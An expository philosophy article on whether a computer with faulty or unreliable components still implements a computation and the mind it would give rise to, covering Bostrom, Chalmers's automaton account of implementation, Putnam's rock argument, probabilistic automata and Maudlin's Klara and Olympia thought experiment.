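# Faulty Components and Degrees of Implementing a Mind

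## What it means for a machine to run a computation, and how its parts can fail

The problem of faulty implementation, in the philosophy of mind, concerns a computer whose program would give rise to a conscious mind on perfect hardware but whose actual parts make mistakes. Anyone who thinks computers could have minds needs some view about whether such a machine has a whole mind, something less than a whole one, or none. Nick Bostrom set out the problem in *Quantity of experience* (2006), a paper mainly about duplicated brains. The problem led him to the idea that an experience might vary in amount without any change in how it feels. He wrote that nobody seemed to have noticed this possibility before. The literature is still small and mostly philosophical, and it relies on thought experiments because nobody has built a machine on which to test the answers.

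### Computationalism and emulation

Computationalism is the view that running a suitable computation is enough for having a mind, including conscious experience. David Chalmers calls this claim computational sufficiency and defends it in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). Bostrom assumes only a weak form, that a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable, very complex program would in fact have experiences, whether or not logic or metaphysics guarantees it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, the computational view is probably the dominant one among computer scientists. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) surveys objections to it. John Searle ties consciousness to the brain's biological causal powers, while Anil Seth and others tie it to the self-maintaining activity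 of living bodies.

The problem of faulty parts therefore depends on computationalism. If computationalism is false, even a flawless machine may have no mind for hardware errors to diminish.

An emulation, for example, is a computer process meant to run the same computation as a particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same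 causal trace that the brain uses, or report that there is none.

No such emulation of a person exists. Zanichelli and colleagues find working models of some behaviours and circuits in worms, flies and larval zebrafish, but only proofs of concept for comprehensive emulation of mice and humans.

### A two-bit counter

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it runs that computation. Chalmers's short definition is that the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation.

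Take a counter that stores two bits, so that it can be in four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. At each step it receives one of two inputs, "hold" or "count". This is a finite-state machine: it has a finite list of states, a finite list of inputs, and a rule for every pairing of the two. Chalmers writes such rules in the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), where the old state and the input fix the new state and the output. The counter needs no separate output, so its whole rule table is this:

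| Current state | Next state on "hold" | Next state on "count" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 |

Three logic gates can update the counter. The input is 1 for "count" and 0 for "hold". An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, computes the carry from the low bit and the input. Two XOR gates, which output 1 only when their inputs differ, then compute the new values of the two bits. Chalmers's full account uses a richer kind of machine, the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of separate component values, but the counter is enough for now.

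A machine's trace is the sequence of states it passes through on one run. If the counter starts at 00 and someone presses "count" four times, its trace is 00, 01, 10, 11, 00. This run uses four of the eight rules in the table and none of the four "hold" rules.

Many things could pass through the same sequence without being a counter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and the other two as "1", the rock has gone through 0101, the trace of a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. But the rock has no tendency to go from T to T+1, and in the evening it would cool instead. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under similar labelling, almost any physical system runs every finite-state machine.

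Chalmers replies that a trace is not enough. The system must be such that if it were in a given state, it would go on to the right next state, and this must apply to every rule in the table, "not just for those whose antecedent states happen to come up". This property is usually called counterfactual robustness. A real counter has it because its gates would have responded correctly if someone had pressed "hold", even though nobody did. Ma and Kanai similarly say that a system that implements a computation has mechanisms that make a systematic difference to its later states when something intervenes on them, and does not merely pass through a sequence that someone can label afterwards.

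In a large machine, the trace covers only a tiny fraction of the table. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, but running at a billion steps a second for a century, it would visit at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. (This figure, the counter below and the calculations based on it are illustrations and do not come from the literature.) Nearly all of the full-table requirement for such a machine therefore concerns situations that never arise.

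*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes Colin Klein's example of a videotape of someone's life, which can go through the same sequence of states without realising a computation, let alone a mind. The example supports requiring a system to match a computation's full table of state transitions, including those that never occur. But the same discussion notes that some philosophers find this requirement hard to square with consciousness, because what a mind experiences presumably depends only on what does happen, not on what could have happened.

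### How parts fail

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the usual reference in dependable computing, defines faults, errors and failures as distinct threats to a system. For minds on faulty hardware, the most important properties of a fault are how long it lasts and whether the computation ever uses the faulty part.

A transient fault occurs at random and makes a gate give a wrong output on one step, without damaging the gate. A permanent fault makes a component always give the wrong output for at least one input. Teaching slides from the University of Pisa define a permanent fault as continuous and stable, remaining until someone corrects it, as with a damaged disk sector.

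A permanent fault does harm only when the run presents the input that triggers it. In course slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute (2014), a fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and hardware faults often cycle between the two. The counter's AND gate can show all of this, on the same run of four counts from 00:

| State of the AND gate | Trace | Rules that are permanently wrong |
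|---|---|---|
| Sound | 00, 01, 10, 11, 00 | None |
| Transient fault on the second step | 00, 01, 00, 01, 10 | None |
| Permanent fault: never carries | 00, 01, 00, 01, 00 | "Count" from 01 and from 11 |
| Permanent fault: carries on "hold" when the low bit is 1 | 00, 01, 10, 11, 00 | "Hold" from 01 and from 11 |

The last row is troublesome because the machine produces a perfect trace without following the whole table. The broken gate makes two of the eight rules false of the machine, but nobody pressed "hold" during the run. If someone had pressed it while the counter stood at 01, the counter would have jumped to 11. Given the inputs it did receive, the machine was bound to produce the right trace, so chance played no part. The corresponding case in an emulated brain might be a damaged circuit for recognising a tune that the emulated person never hears during the run.

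A transient fault, by contrast, can ruin the trace but leaves no rule permanently wrong. A machine prone to such faults follows each of its rules with a probability below 1.

### Lucky runs and typical runs

The error rate, written ε, is the probability that a component gives the wrong output on one step. One of Bostrom's examples is an AND gate with ε = 0.01, which gives the right output with probability 0.99 whatever its inputs.

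A component's error rate counts its wrong outputs, and a malfunctioning component can still give the right output. Bostrom describes a gate that follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise may pick an output at random. If it picks by a fair coin, half of its malfunctions give the right output, so it malfunctions 5% of the time but has an error rate of 2.5%.

Suppose now that every gate in a machine has the same ε and that errors are independent of one another. A run with N gate operations contains no error with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. At ε = 0.01 the figures fall very quickly:

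| Gate operations | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |

A lucky run is one in which an unreliable machine happens to produce exactly the trace of its target computation, the error-free computation it was built to run. Lucky runs are common when the computation has a hundred operations, but they practically never occur when it has a million.

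A run with no errors is always lucky, but a run with errors can be too if the trace records only the stored bits and not each gate's output. In the counter, if the carry is wrong and the high-bit XOR gate then also gives a wrong output, the two errors cancel and the right bit is stored. This raises the chance of a correct step only from 0.9703 to 0.9704. In machines with redundant parts the effect can be large, and then it matters a good deal whether one looks for errors in the gate outputs or only in the stored bits.

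Real emulations would need far more than a million operations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁴ arithmetical operations per second. To have a 50% chance of running for one second without error, the simulation would need an error rate below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per operation. Each operation takes many gates, so the error rate per gate would have to be even lower. At ε = 0.01, an emulated mind could in principle run without error by luck, but no one will ever see this happen.

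Lucky runs are still of philosophical interest because they separate how a machine is built from what it does, which usually go together. The same machine, with the same parts and the same ε, can produce the target trace on Monday and lose it on Tuesday. This difference should not matter if the mind depends on how the machine is built, but it could matter a great deal if the mind depends on what the machine actually did.

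With three gates per step and ε = 0.01, the counter makes its first error after about 33 steps on average. It might, for example, go from 01 to 00 instead of 10. After that it mostly counts correctly, but from the wrong place, so its state differs from the target's until a later error brings it back. About 99% of its gate operations are still correct, so a typical run can follow the rules nearly all the time and still depart from the target trace early on. Bostrom concludes that a computer with highly unreliable parts will typically fail to implement a complex program, since it usually does not even mimic it.

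How to describe a faulty run depends partly on one's theory of computation. Suppose a computer programmed to compute one function malfunctions and gives a different output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on a causal account like Chalmers's, the causal process the computer went through counts as computing some other function. On the mechanistic account, which defines computing systems by what their parts have the function of doing, the computer has miscomputed the original function. A faulty emulation could therefore be a bad run of one mind's computation or a good run of some other computation.

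Brains are noisy too, which complicates emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that an emulation may diverge from the original brain, or from another copy of itself, through noise or chaos, and still succeed if its behavior stays within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances. They also suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, some departures from the exact trace are harmless. But hardware errors can be much larger, since one flipped bit can turn a small stored number into a huge one.

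### The two questions

Two questions are left. Does a faulty machine run the target computation only to a degree? If so, should its pains and pleasures weigh less in ethical comparisons than those of the same mind on sound hardware?

There are four main views on whether a machine can run a computation to a degree. On the all-or-nothing view, a machine either meets the conditions for running the computation or it doesn't. If only the actual run matters, an unreliable machine whose parts happen to give the right outputs produces the same mind as a perfect machine. A stricter version also requires the parts to have worked as they were built to, so a broken gate that gives the right output by accident does not count. Bostrom holds that experience comes in fractions, so a moderately unreliable machine on a lucky run produces less than one whole unit of experience, though the experience feels no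 different.

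## Implementation as all or nothing: Chalmers's automata and the reliability condition

Chalmers's account of implementation is the most developed version of the all-or-nothing view. He worked it out in reply to Putnam's argument that a rock runs every finite-state machine, and much of the reply depends on the requirement that the right states *reliably* cause the right successor states. Whether a machine with unreliable parts implements a given automaton therefore depends on how reliable those transitions must be.

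### Putnam's rock

Putnam published the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It applies to inputless machines, in which each state alone determines the next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs it step by step. The example is a machine that alternates forever between two states, A and B. Putnam wants to show that an ordinary object, such as a rock, runs this machine from 12:00 to 12:07, passing through ABABABA at one state a minute.

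1. The rock's total physical state, specified in perfect detail, never repeats. Putnam's reason is that every ordinary object receives gravitational and electromagnetic signals from some natural clock.
2. Divide the period into seven one-minute stages. Group all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute into a region s₁, those of the second minute into s₂, and so on up to s₇. Since no total state recurs, the regions do not overlap.
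3. Define a physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock now goes through *abababa*, just as the machine goes through ABABABA.
5. The transitions are also causal, Putnam says, because the laws of physics, the rock's state and the conditions at its boundary together determine what the rock does next.

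The same method works for any inputless machine and any object whose states never repeat. So if running some inputless machine is enough for having a mind, the rock has a mind. Shagrir adds in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a human brain would also run every such machine, so each of us should have all possible minds at once.

An obvious objection is that *a* and *b* are artificial, since only Putnam's purposes unite the rock's first, third, fifth and seventh minutes. Chalmers does not rely on this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he thinks the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

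### What the rock lacks

Chalmers objects instead to the kind of conditional that Putnam uses. The rock satisfies it because whenever the rock was in *a* during those seven minutes, it went on to *b*. Counterfactual robustness requires what Chalmers calls a strong conditional, which means that the system would go on to *b* however it came to be in *a*. He leaves open whether to make an exception for extraordinary environmental circumstances.

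The rock fails this test even for the transitions it went through, because a slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 could have pushed it into a state outside both *a* and *b*. Putnam's argument that *a* determines *b* assumes the boundary conditions during the following minute. Chalmers replies that this is illegitimate, because the present state alone has to determine the next one.

The rock also fails to implement transitions that it never went through. Suppose the machine has further states, with rules that take C to D and D to E. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify which states of the rock would count as C, and even if we chose some, we would have no reason to expect the rock to move from them to a state that counts as D. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that transitions which never occur cannot matter to conscious experience, a challenge Chalmers leaves for separate treatment.

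An unreliable computer on a lucky run resembles the rock in that its gates gave the right outputs but might have given wrong ones. The two differ in degree. Almost any disturbance would have upset the rock's sequence, while a gate with an error rate of 0.01 gives the right output 99 times in 100. Chalmers's objection clearly excludes the rock, but it does not settle how reliable a system must be to avoid exclusion.

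### A clock, a dial and an input memory

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's result can be rescued with a small change, by assuming that the object contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever its surroundings do. A dial is a part that can be in any of many states and stays in whichever one it is in, such as marks on a rock.

Take a machine with four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. Write [i, j] for the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j, and suppose the dial is at 1 on the actual run. Let [i, 1] stand for A when i is odd and for B when i is even. This run never reaches C or D, so we can use dial position 2 for those states. Let [i, 2] stand for C when i is odd and for D when i is even. All four strong conditionals are then true. For example, if the object were in a state that stands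 for C, the clock would tick and put it in a state that stands for D. Provided the clock never runs out of states, any object with a clock and a dial implements every inputless machine.

Since the clock can be as dependable as we like, reliability alone does not block Putnam's argument. Chalmers concludes that inputless machines are too simple to describe a mind. Their states form a line that ends in a loop, or a few such lines, without branching. Human beings would have acted differently if their surroundings had been different, and he takes that sensitivity to be essential to a cognitive system.

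Machines with inputs do branch, and for these Putnam claimed only that an object with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every machine with that pattern. The clock and dial are not enough even for this, because the object must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. But Chalmers finds that a dial and an input memory would be enough, where an input memory is a part that, like a list of the inputs, enters a different state for every possible history of them.

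The consequences are odd. A device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, once given a dial and an input memory, implements a device that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. Likewise, any two people with the same behavioural dispositions would run the same machines, and therefore, on this theory, have the same mind, as long as both carried a video camera and a dial.

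### The combinatorial-state automaton

Chalmers thinks the trouble arises because the states of these machines are labels without internal parts, so a mapping can group physical states almost arbitrarily. His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a vector of component values [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. A rule for each component determines its new value from the old values of the components and the inputs. Memory cells in a computer and squares on a Turing machine's tape are examples of components.

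Chalmers wrote this version of the definition in 1993 for his paper on the foundations of cognitive science. A physical system P implements a CSA M if we can divide P's internal states into components [s¹, s², …] and map the values of each onto the values of the matching component of M, and do the same for inputs and outputs, so that P obeys every transition rule of M. Suppose a rule takes the state [S¹, S², …] and the input [I¹, …, Iᵏ] to the new state [S′¹, S′², …] and the output [O¹, …, Oˡ]. P obeys this rule if being in a state that maps to [S¹, S², …] and receiving an input that maps to [I¹, …, Iᵏ] *reliably causes* P to enter a state that maps to [S′¹, S′², …] and to produce an output that maps to [O¹, …, Oˡ].

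Chalmers also requires the components to be independent, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give each its own physical region. Without a condition like this, a mapping could define every component from the state of the whole object, and the CSA would be no harder to implement than a machine whose states have no parts. He admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from place to place.

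Chalmers illustrates how demanding this is with a CSA of 1,000 components, each with 10 possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states and so at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, each of which specifies one successor from at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies every rule is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros, so a wall has no realistic chance of running such a machine by accident.

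A few false implementations still qualify. Chalmers describes a system with three components that respond to input I by each storing the previous state of all three, along with I. If the components were *a*, *b* and *c*, each becomes the string *abcI*. Every component now contains the whole history, so one can label its contents with whatever value the target CSA requires. But the strings triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as the originals. A system with n components grows by a factor of n each time, so one that imitated a brain in this way would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

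Chalmers is confident that no physically possible object works like this, but he still thinks a better definition would exclude the growing system, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. He leaves the details open.

### A three-part machine with one bad part

The two-bit counter from the previous section becomes a three-component CSA if we add a flag that records whether the counter has ever gone past 11. Write its state as [H, L, F], for the high bit, the low bit and the flag. (This machine and the calculations about it are illustrations and do not come from the literature.)

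| Component | New value |
|---|---|
| High bit, H | Flips if the input is "count" and L is 1; otherwise stays the same |
| Low bit, L | Flips if the input is "count"; otherwise stays the same |
| Flag, F | Becomes 1 if the input is "count" and H and L are both 1; otherwise stays the same |

Four counts take the CSA from [0,0,0] through [0,1,0], [1,0,0] and [1,1,0] to [0,0,1]. With eight possible states and two inputs, it has 16 rules. A machine with three memory cells and working circuits obeys all 16, so it implements the CSA.

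Suppose the high bit has one of the counter's earlier permanent faults, so that it also flips on "hold" whenever L is 1. Four of the 16 rules are then false of the machine, and it does not implement the CSA. Relabelling its states or inputs cannot help, because the CSA has an input that leaves every state unchanged and the broken machine has none. The machine fails to implement the CSA even during a run of four counts, which never triggers the fault. It does perfectly implement another CSA, whose table has those four entries changed.

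Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, argues that cognitive scientists rarely propose CSAs. They usually explain a capacity by saying that the system computes a familiar mathematical function. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the eye and brain compute a function that picks out edges. The system must still make the right transitions reliably, and for every argument of the function. But if the observed errors do not fit, a theorist may decide that the device computes the function over a narrower domain. On this approach, the broken counter still works as a counter for every case except "hold" with the low bit at 1. Narrowing the domain can accommodate permanent faults, which always occur in the same place, but not errors that can occur anywhere.

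Suppose instead that the fault is transient, so that on each step, whatever the state and input, the high bit takes the wrong value with probability 0.01. Each of the 16 rules specifies the whole new state, including the high bit, so the machine follows each rule with probability 0.99. Whether this machine comes closer to implementing the CSA than the one with the permanent fault depends on what "reliably" means. If it means without exception, the machine with the transient fault satisfies none of the rules, while the one with the permanent fault satisfies 12. If 99% is reliable enough, the machine with the transient fault satisfies all 16 and fully implements the CSA, while the other still does not.

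The loss looks smaller if we check components separately, which Chalmers allows when each component's new value depends on only a few others. The low bit has four local rules, the high bit has eight and the flag has 16. The transient fault affects only the high bit's rules, so the low bit and the flag still fully implement a smaller CSA that treats the high bit as one of its inputs. Similarly, a faulty emulation could fail to run a person's whole computation but still run large parts of it perfectly.

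The definition also ignores how a part fails. In *Beyond Formal Structure*, Miłkowski (2011) imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber that reads "T" or "F" from a paper tape and replaces it with the opposite. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper. He argues that one could predict the tear from an engineer's blueprint but not from a CSA description, which leaves out wear. He thinks this matters because breakdowns, such as brain lesions, are among the best evidence of which computation a system runs.

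Miłkowski instead proposes that a machine implements its complete causal structure. A description of that structure covers both the correct transitions under normal conditions and the interventions that would make the machine malfunction. On this view, we can still call the device with the torn tape a negation machine that has worn out. A gate that errs once in 100 steps under normal conditions is harder to account for, because its errors are part of its ordinary working.

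### How reliable is reliable enough?

Chalmers never gave a figure for the required reliability, and his wording varied. In 1996 he asked that a system make the right transition "in all (or perhaps most) situations" in which it is in the relevant state. In the earlier paper he said that computations over continuous quantities can never be reliably implemented, "only approximately implemented", because physical systems are noisy. He thought this did no harm to artificial intelligence, since digital machines can approximate those computations too. But approximate implementation is not all or nothing, and he did not say how good the approximation has to be.

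Other accounts also use the word "reliably" without giving a figure for how reliable a system must be. Rescorla's *A theory of computational implementation* (2014) replaces Chalmers's mapping with the condition that a computational model accurately describe the system, but still requires the system to "reliably transit" between its states. *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, by Campbell and Yang, defends a simpler counterfactual account on which a system computes a function if it would reliably evolve from any input state it was put into to the matching output state.

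Chalmers introduced strong conditionals to exclude rocks and walls, but even a very lenient reliability requirement would do that. For the CSA with 1,000 components, suppose that a system obeys a rule if it follows it one time in 100. No state can have more than 100 successors that each occur at least 1% of the time, so the chance that the correct successor is among them is at most 100 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance of satisfying all the rules is still less than one in a number with about 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros. (This calculation extends Chalmers's.) A wall would almost certainly fail at 1% as well as at 99.9999%, so excluding walls gives no reason to prefer one figure to another.

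It is also unclear whether the figure should apply to single components or to the whole state. If each of 1,000 components errs independently with probability 0.001, the whole new state is correct only 37% of the time. The same is true of a billion independent components with an error rate of one in a billion. A threshold for whole states would exclude nearly any large machine, while a threshold for single components would include machines that almost never enter the correct overall state.

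The error rate depends on which computation one has in mind. Shagrir describes a gate with two inputs that emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, under 2.5 volts if both are under 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If we read everything above 5 volts as 1, it is an AND gate. If we read everything above 2.5 volts as 1, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose noise sometimes makes the gate emit 3 volts when both inputs are at 1 volt. The AND gate's error rate is then zero, because 3 volts still counts as 0, but the OR gate's is above zero, because 3 volts counts as 1.

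Two thresholds for the error rate are not arbitrary. One is zero, which is sharp but excludes every real machine and presumably every brain, so the thesis that running the right computation is enough for a mind would be true of nothing. The other is one half, at least for components with two values. Below one half, a component's most likely next value is still the correct one, while at one half its next value is random and independent of the current state. This threshold fits a literal reading of Chalmers's "most", but it would admit machines that are almost pure noise. With 1,000 such components and an error rate of 0.49, a step gets about 510 values right on average. Coin tosses would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16.

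*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) takes a more physical approach, in which a system implements an abstract transition rule when

Π ∘ F = G ∘ Π.

Here F is the system's physical evolution over one step, Π assigns each physical state its abstract label, and G is the abstract rule. The equation requires that letting the system evolve and then reading its label give the same result as reading its label and then applying the rule. For real systems, the paper also proposes that each abstract state must correspond to a distinguishable physical region, and that the system must move from each region to the correct next one despite noise. A gate would clearly meet this condition if its voltage varied by half a volt and the boundary between 0 and 1 lay 2 volts away.

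This comes close to a principled all-or-nothing test, because the margins are built into the machine and nobody has to choose a percentage. It works when the noise has a maximum size. If the noise has no maximum and large disturbances are just rare, the voltage will eventually cross the boundary, and we need a figure for how rare those disturbances must be.

Egan's idea of use offers another way to set the standard. A rock is useless as a calculator even if some pattern in its atoms mirrors addition, because people cannot detect the pattern. Egan argues that the level of detail at which a device has to get things right depends on what the system using its output can discriminate. The same could apply to reliability, though she does not say so. The parts of an emulated visual system would then be reliable enough if the rest of the emulation could work with their output. This is a reasonable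 standard for a part, but it is less clear who or what the user would be for the whole mind. If the user is an outside observer, then whether the machine has a mind depends on the observer.

Any sharp threshold also faces a problem from Chalmers's own argument that experience depends on causal organisation. He asks us to imagine a brain with a silicon copy of one circuit installed beside the original and a switch between them. If flipping the switch changed the brain's experience, say from red to blue, its processing would still be exactly as before, so it could not notice the change. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience stays the same. But a machine could have a knob that raises its error rate from just under the threshold to just over it. If someone turns the knob during a second in which no error occurs, the processing is the same as it would have been, yet the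 mind is supposed to vanish. Chalmers could answer that the knob alters the machine's causal organisation, as the silicon copy does not. That is correct, but it is still odd for experience to change without making any difference to what the system does.

The remaining option is to accept that "reliably" is vague, as "tall" is. Clear cases would remain clear, but for some machines there would be no fact about whether they have a mind, which conflicts with Chalmers's claim that "implementation is a determinate matter". He set aside the distinction between natural and unnatural states because nobody could state it objectively, and a cut-off at 99% or 99.9% has the same defect. The definition works well for deciding whether a wall runs a word processor, where no intermediate cases arise, but much less well for faulty computers.

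### A noisy machine as a perfect implementation of something else

Implementation can remain all or nothing without a threshold. A machine that follows its rules 99% of the time may fail to implement the target computation, but it perfectly implements a probabilistic automaton whose rules give those transitions a 99% probability. Putnam defined what it is for a system to fit a probabilistic automaton in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), and Chalmers cites that definition as an example of the standard approach. He adds that his own account extends to probabilistic automata "by making simple changes", but he doesn't write them out.

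The definition might be changed so that, for every state S and input I, a probabilistic CSA gives a probability p(S′, O′ | S, I) to each possible next state S′ and output O′, where S, I, S′ and O′ are vectors as before and the probabilities for each S and I add up to 1. A physical system P would then implement it if there is a division of P into components and a mapping, as before, such that the following is true for every S, I, S′ and O′. If P is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, the chance that this causes P to enter a state that maps to S′, with an output that maps to O′, is exactly p(S′, O′ | S, I). An ordinary CSA is the special case in which one outcome always has probability 1.

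When the three-part counter with the transient fault is in state [0,1,0] and the input is "count", its probabilistic CSA gives probability 0.99 to [1,0,0], 0.01 to [0,0,0] and zero to the other six states. The machine fits this table and the 15 others like it exactly, on every run. So a lucky run and a run full of errors are equally good runs of the same automaton, and no trace the machine can produce counts as a failure to implement it.

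Information theory points in the same direction. Anderson and Piccinini, in *The Physical Signature of Computation*, defend what they call the robust mapping account. It requires the physical states to carry neither more nor less information about the computation, as it unfolds, than the computational states they map onto. If we apply this strictly to a memory cell that copies a random bit with an error rate of 0.01, the cell retains about 0.92 bits of information about the original, and a perfect copy would retain 1. The noisy cell therefore seems to fall short of implementing an exact copy. Against a computation whose rule is to copy with 1% noise, it carries just the right amount. (The application to faulty cells is an illustration and does not come from their account.)

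The best argument for the probabilistic answer is that brains are noisy. Chalmers argues that the background noise in biological systems would wash out any very fine precision, so a digital simulation need only produce behaviour the brain might have produced if the noise had been slightly different. If so, the computation that gives rise to a human mind may already contain probabilities, and a machine that followed fixed rules without error would run a less noisy computation than the brain does.

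Hardware errors can then disappear from the account. Suppose that some two-valued part of a brain takes its less usual value 2% of the time, and that an engineer wants to emulate it on a component with an error rate of 0.1%. She programs the component to flip at random 1.904% of the time. Allowing for the rare cases in which a programmed flip and a hardware error cancel out, the total is 2%. The emulation therefore implements the brain's probabilistic automaton as well on faulty parts as it would on perfect ones. This explains why the brain's own noise, which Sandberg and Bostrom suggest as a standard, is a sensible limit on hardware errors. The method works only when the hardware errors are rarer than the brain's, independent of everything else, and of the same kind. The huge errors that a single flipped bit can cause are not of the same kind.

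The definition requires exact probabilities, which are continuous quantities, so a part that errs 2.001% of the time strictly implements a different automaton from one that errs 2% of the time. Every noisy machine perfectly implements the automaton that describes its own noise, but hardly any machine perfectly implements one specified in advance. Chalmers's remark that continuous computations are only ever approximately implemented applies here too.

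Pure noise, such as a row of 1,000 fair coins tossed at every step, also implements a probabilistic CSA. Every next state has probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, whatever the current state. Campbell and Yang accept that every deterministic system computes some function, but they note that this result does not extend to indeterministic systems, whose inputs leave their outputs open. It does extend to them once rules can have probabilities. Chalmers can reply, as he does for ordinary automata, that it is harmless for everything to run some computation as long as few things run any given complex one, and the coins run only a very simple one.

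Matthias Scheutz's criticism raises a problem for that reply. *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (Scheutz 1999) argues that accounts which match physical states to computational states cannot overcome Putnam's theorem, and proposes replacing them with the idea of a system realising a function. In a later paper that Shagrir quotes, Scheutz warns that if we may group physical states as we please, simple deterministic systems can be seen to implement "complex, infinite, and non-deterministic computations". A probabilistic account has the same problem, because grouping many distinct physical states under one label can easily make a deterministic machine look random. The probabilistic reply therefore needs limits on grouping at least as much as the original definition does.

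The coins cause a further problem for anyone who wants to say which probabilistic automata have minds. Suppose a machine emulates a target CSA with 1,000 two-valued components, and each component errs independently at the same rate, ε. At ε = 0 the machine runs the target. As ε rises, it fully implements a series of increasingly noisy probabilistic CSAs, and at ε = 0.5 it has become the row of coins, whatever the target was. Emulations of two different minds, with the same number of components, therefore end up as the same automaton. If that automaton has no mind, or does not have both of those minds, then at least one of them must disappear or change somewhere between 0 and 0.5.

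Every machine in the series fully implements its own automaton, so the definition of implementation does not determine where this happens. The probabilistic answer still needs a threshold, but in the theory of which computations have minds rather than in the theory of implementation. For an emulation, it is natural to suggest that the noisy automaton has the original mind if it is close enough to the target, which requires a numerical measure of closeness.

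## The view that only the actual run matters

Raising a machine's error rate during a second in which no errors occur changes nothing the machine does, so it is hard to see how it could affect a mind. One response is that experience depends only on what actually happens. On this view, what the machine would have done with other inputs makes no difference to the mind, and neither do failures that its parts could have had but didn't. The best-known arguments for this view come from critics of computationalism who were not writing about unreliable hardware, so applying them to error rates takes an extra step.

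### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine can physically do while still running a program that supposedly produces an experience. He argues that the following claims cannot all be true:

- Sufficiency: for any type of experience, such as a toothache, there is some program, starting tape and sequence of states such that any machine that goes through the sequence by running the program on that tape has the experience.
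- Necessity: a system has the experience only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: two systems that engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

A computationalist needs the first two. Maudlin supports the third by pointing out that a pain is complete while someone feels it, so only what happens at the time should matter. Putting an inert object near a system, without causal contact, should neither create nor remove a pain.

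Maudlin's argument starts with Klara, a clockwork machine, perhaps as large as the solar system, that runs the right program. She is a Turing machine, which means she follows a table of rules for reading and changing symbols on a tape. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Suppose she has a toothache while running the program for a certain number of steps on a certain tape. Maudlin then describes a machine that does less, Olympia.

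1. Rearrange the troughs so that Klara visits them in order from left to right. If the program takes her back to an earlier trough, put a second trough at the new place and join the two with a pipe, so that they work as one. With a map of the changes, Klara still runs the same program.
2. Replace Klara with an armature that travels along the row. At each trough it does whatever Klara did at that step, which is to fill the trough, empty it or leave it alone. It does this whatever the trough contains.
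3. Put a float in each trough and hold it with a latch, which the armature releases as it passes. Set each float to the level that the water will have at that moment on the original run. On the original tape no float moves, but on any tape that would have made Klara behave differently, at least one will.
4. Beside each trough, put a copy of Klara, frozen by a block of wood between her gears in the state that she would be in at that step. Run a chain from the block to the float. If the float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the armature. A final copy takes over when the armature reaches the end.

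After the second step, Olympia reproduces Klara's run but ignores her data. Maudlin says that she computes at most a constant function, so by the necessity condition she has no toothache. After the fourth step she would respond correctly to every possible tape, so she runs Klara's program and by the sufficiency condition she does have one. But on the original tape the chains hang slack and the copies never move. The armature only passes along the troughs and releases some latches, just as it would if the copies were not there. By supervenience, adding the copies cannot have produced a toothache.

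A computationalist might answer that the physical activity does differ between the two cases, because they would have unfolded differently from each other if the tape had been different. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball game. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them would have changed its path after a different push.

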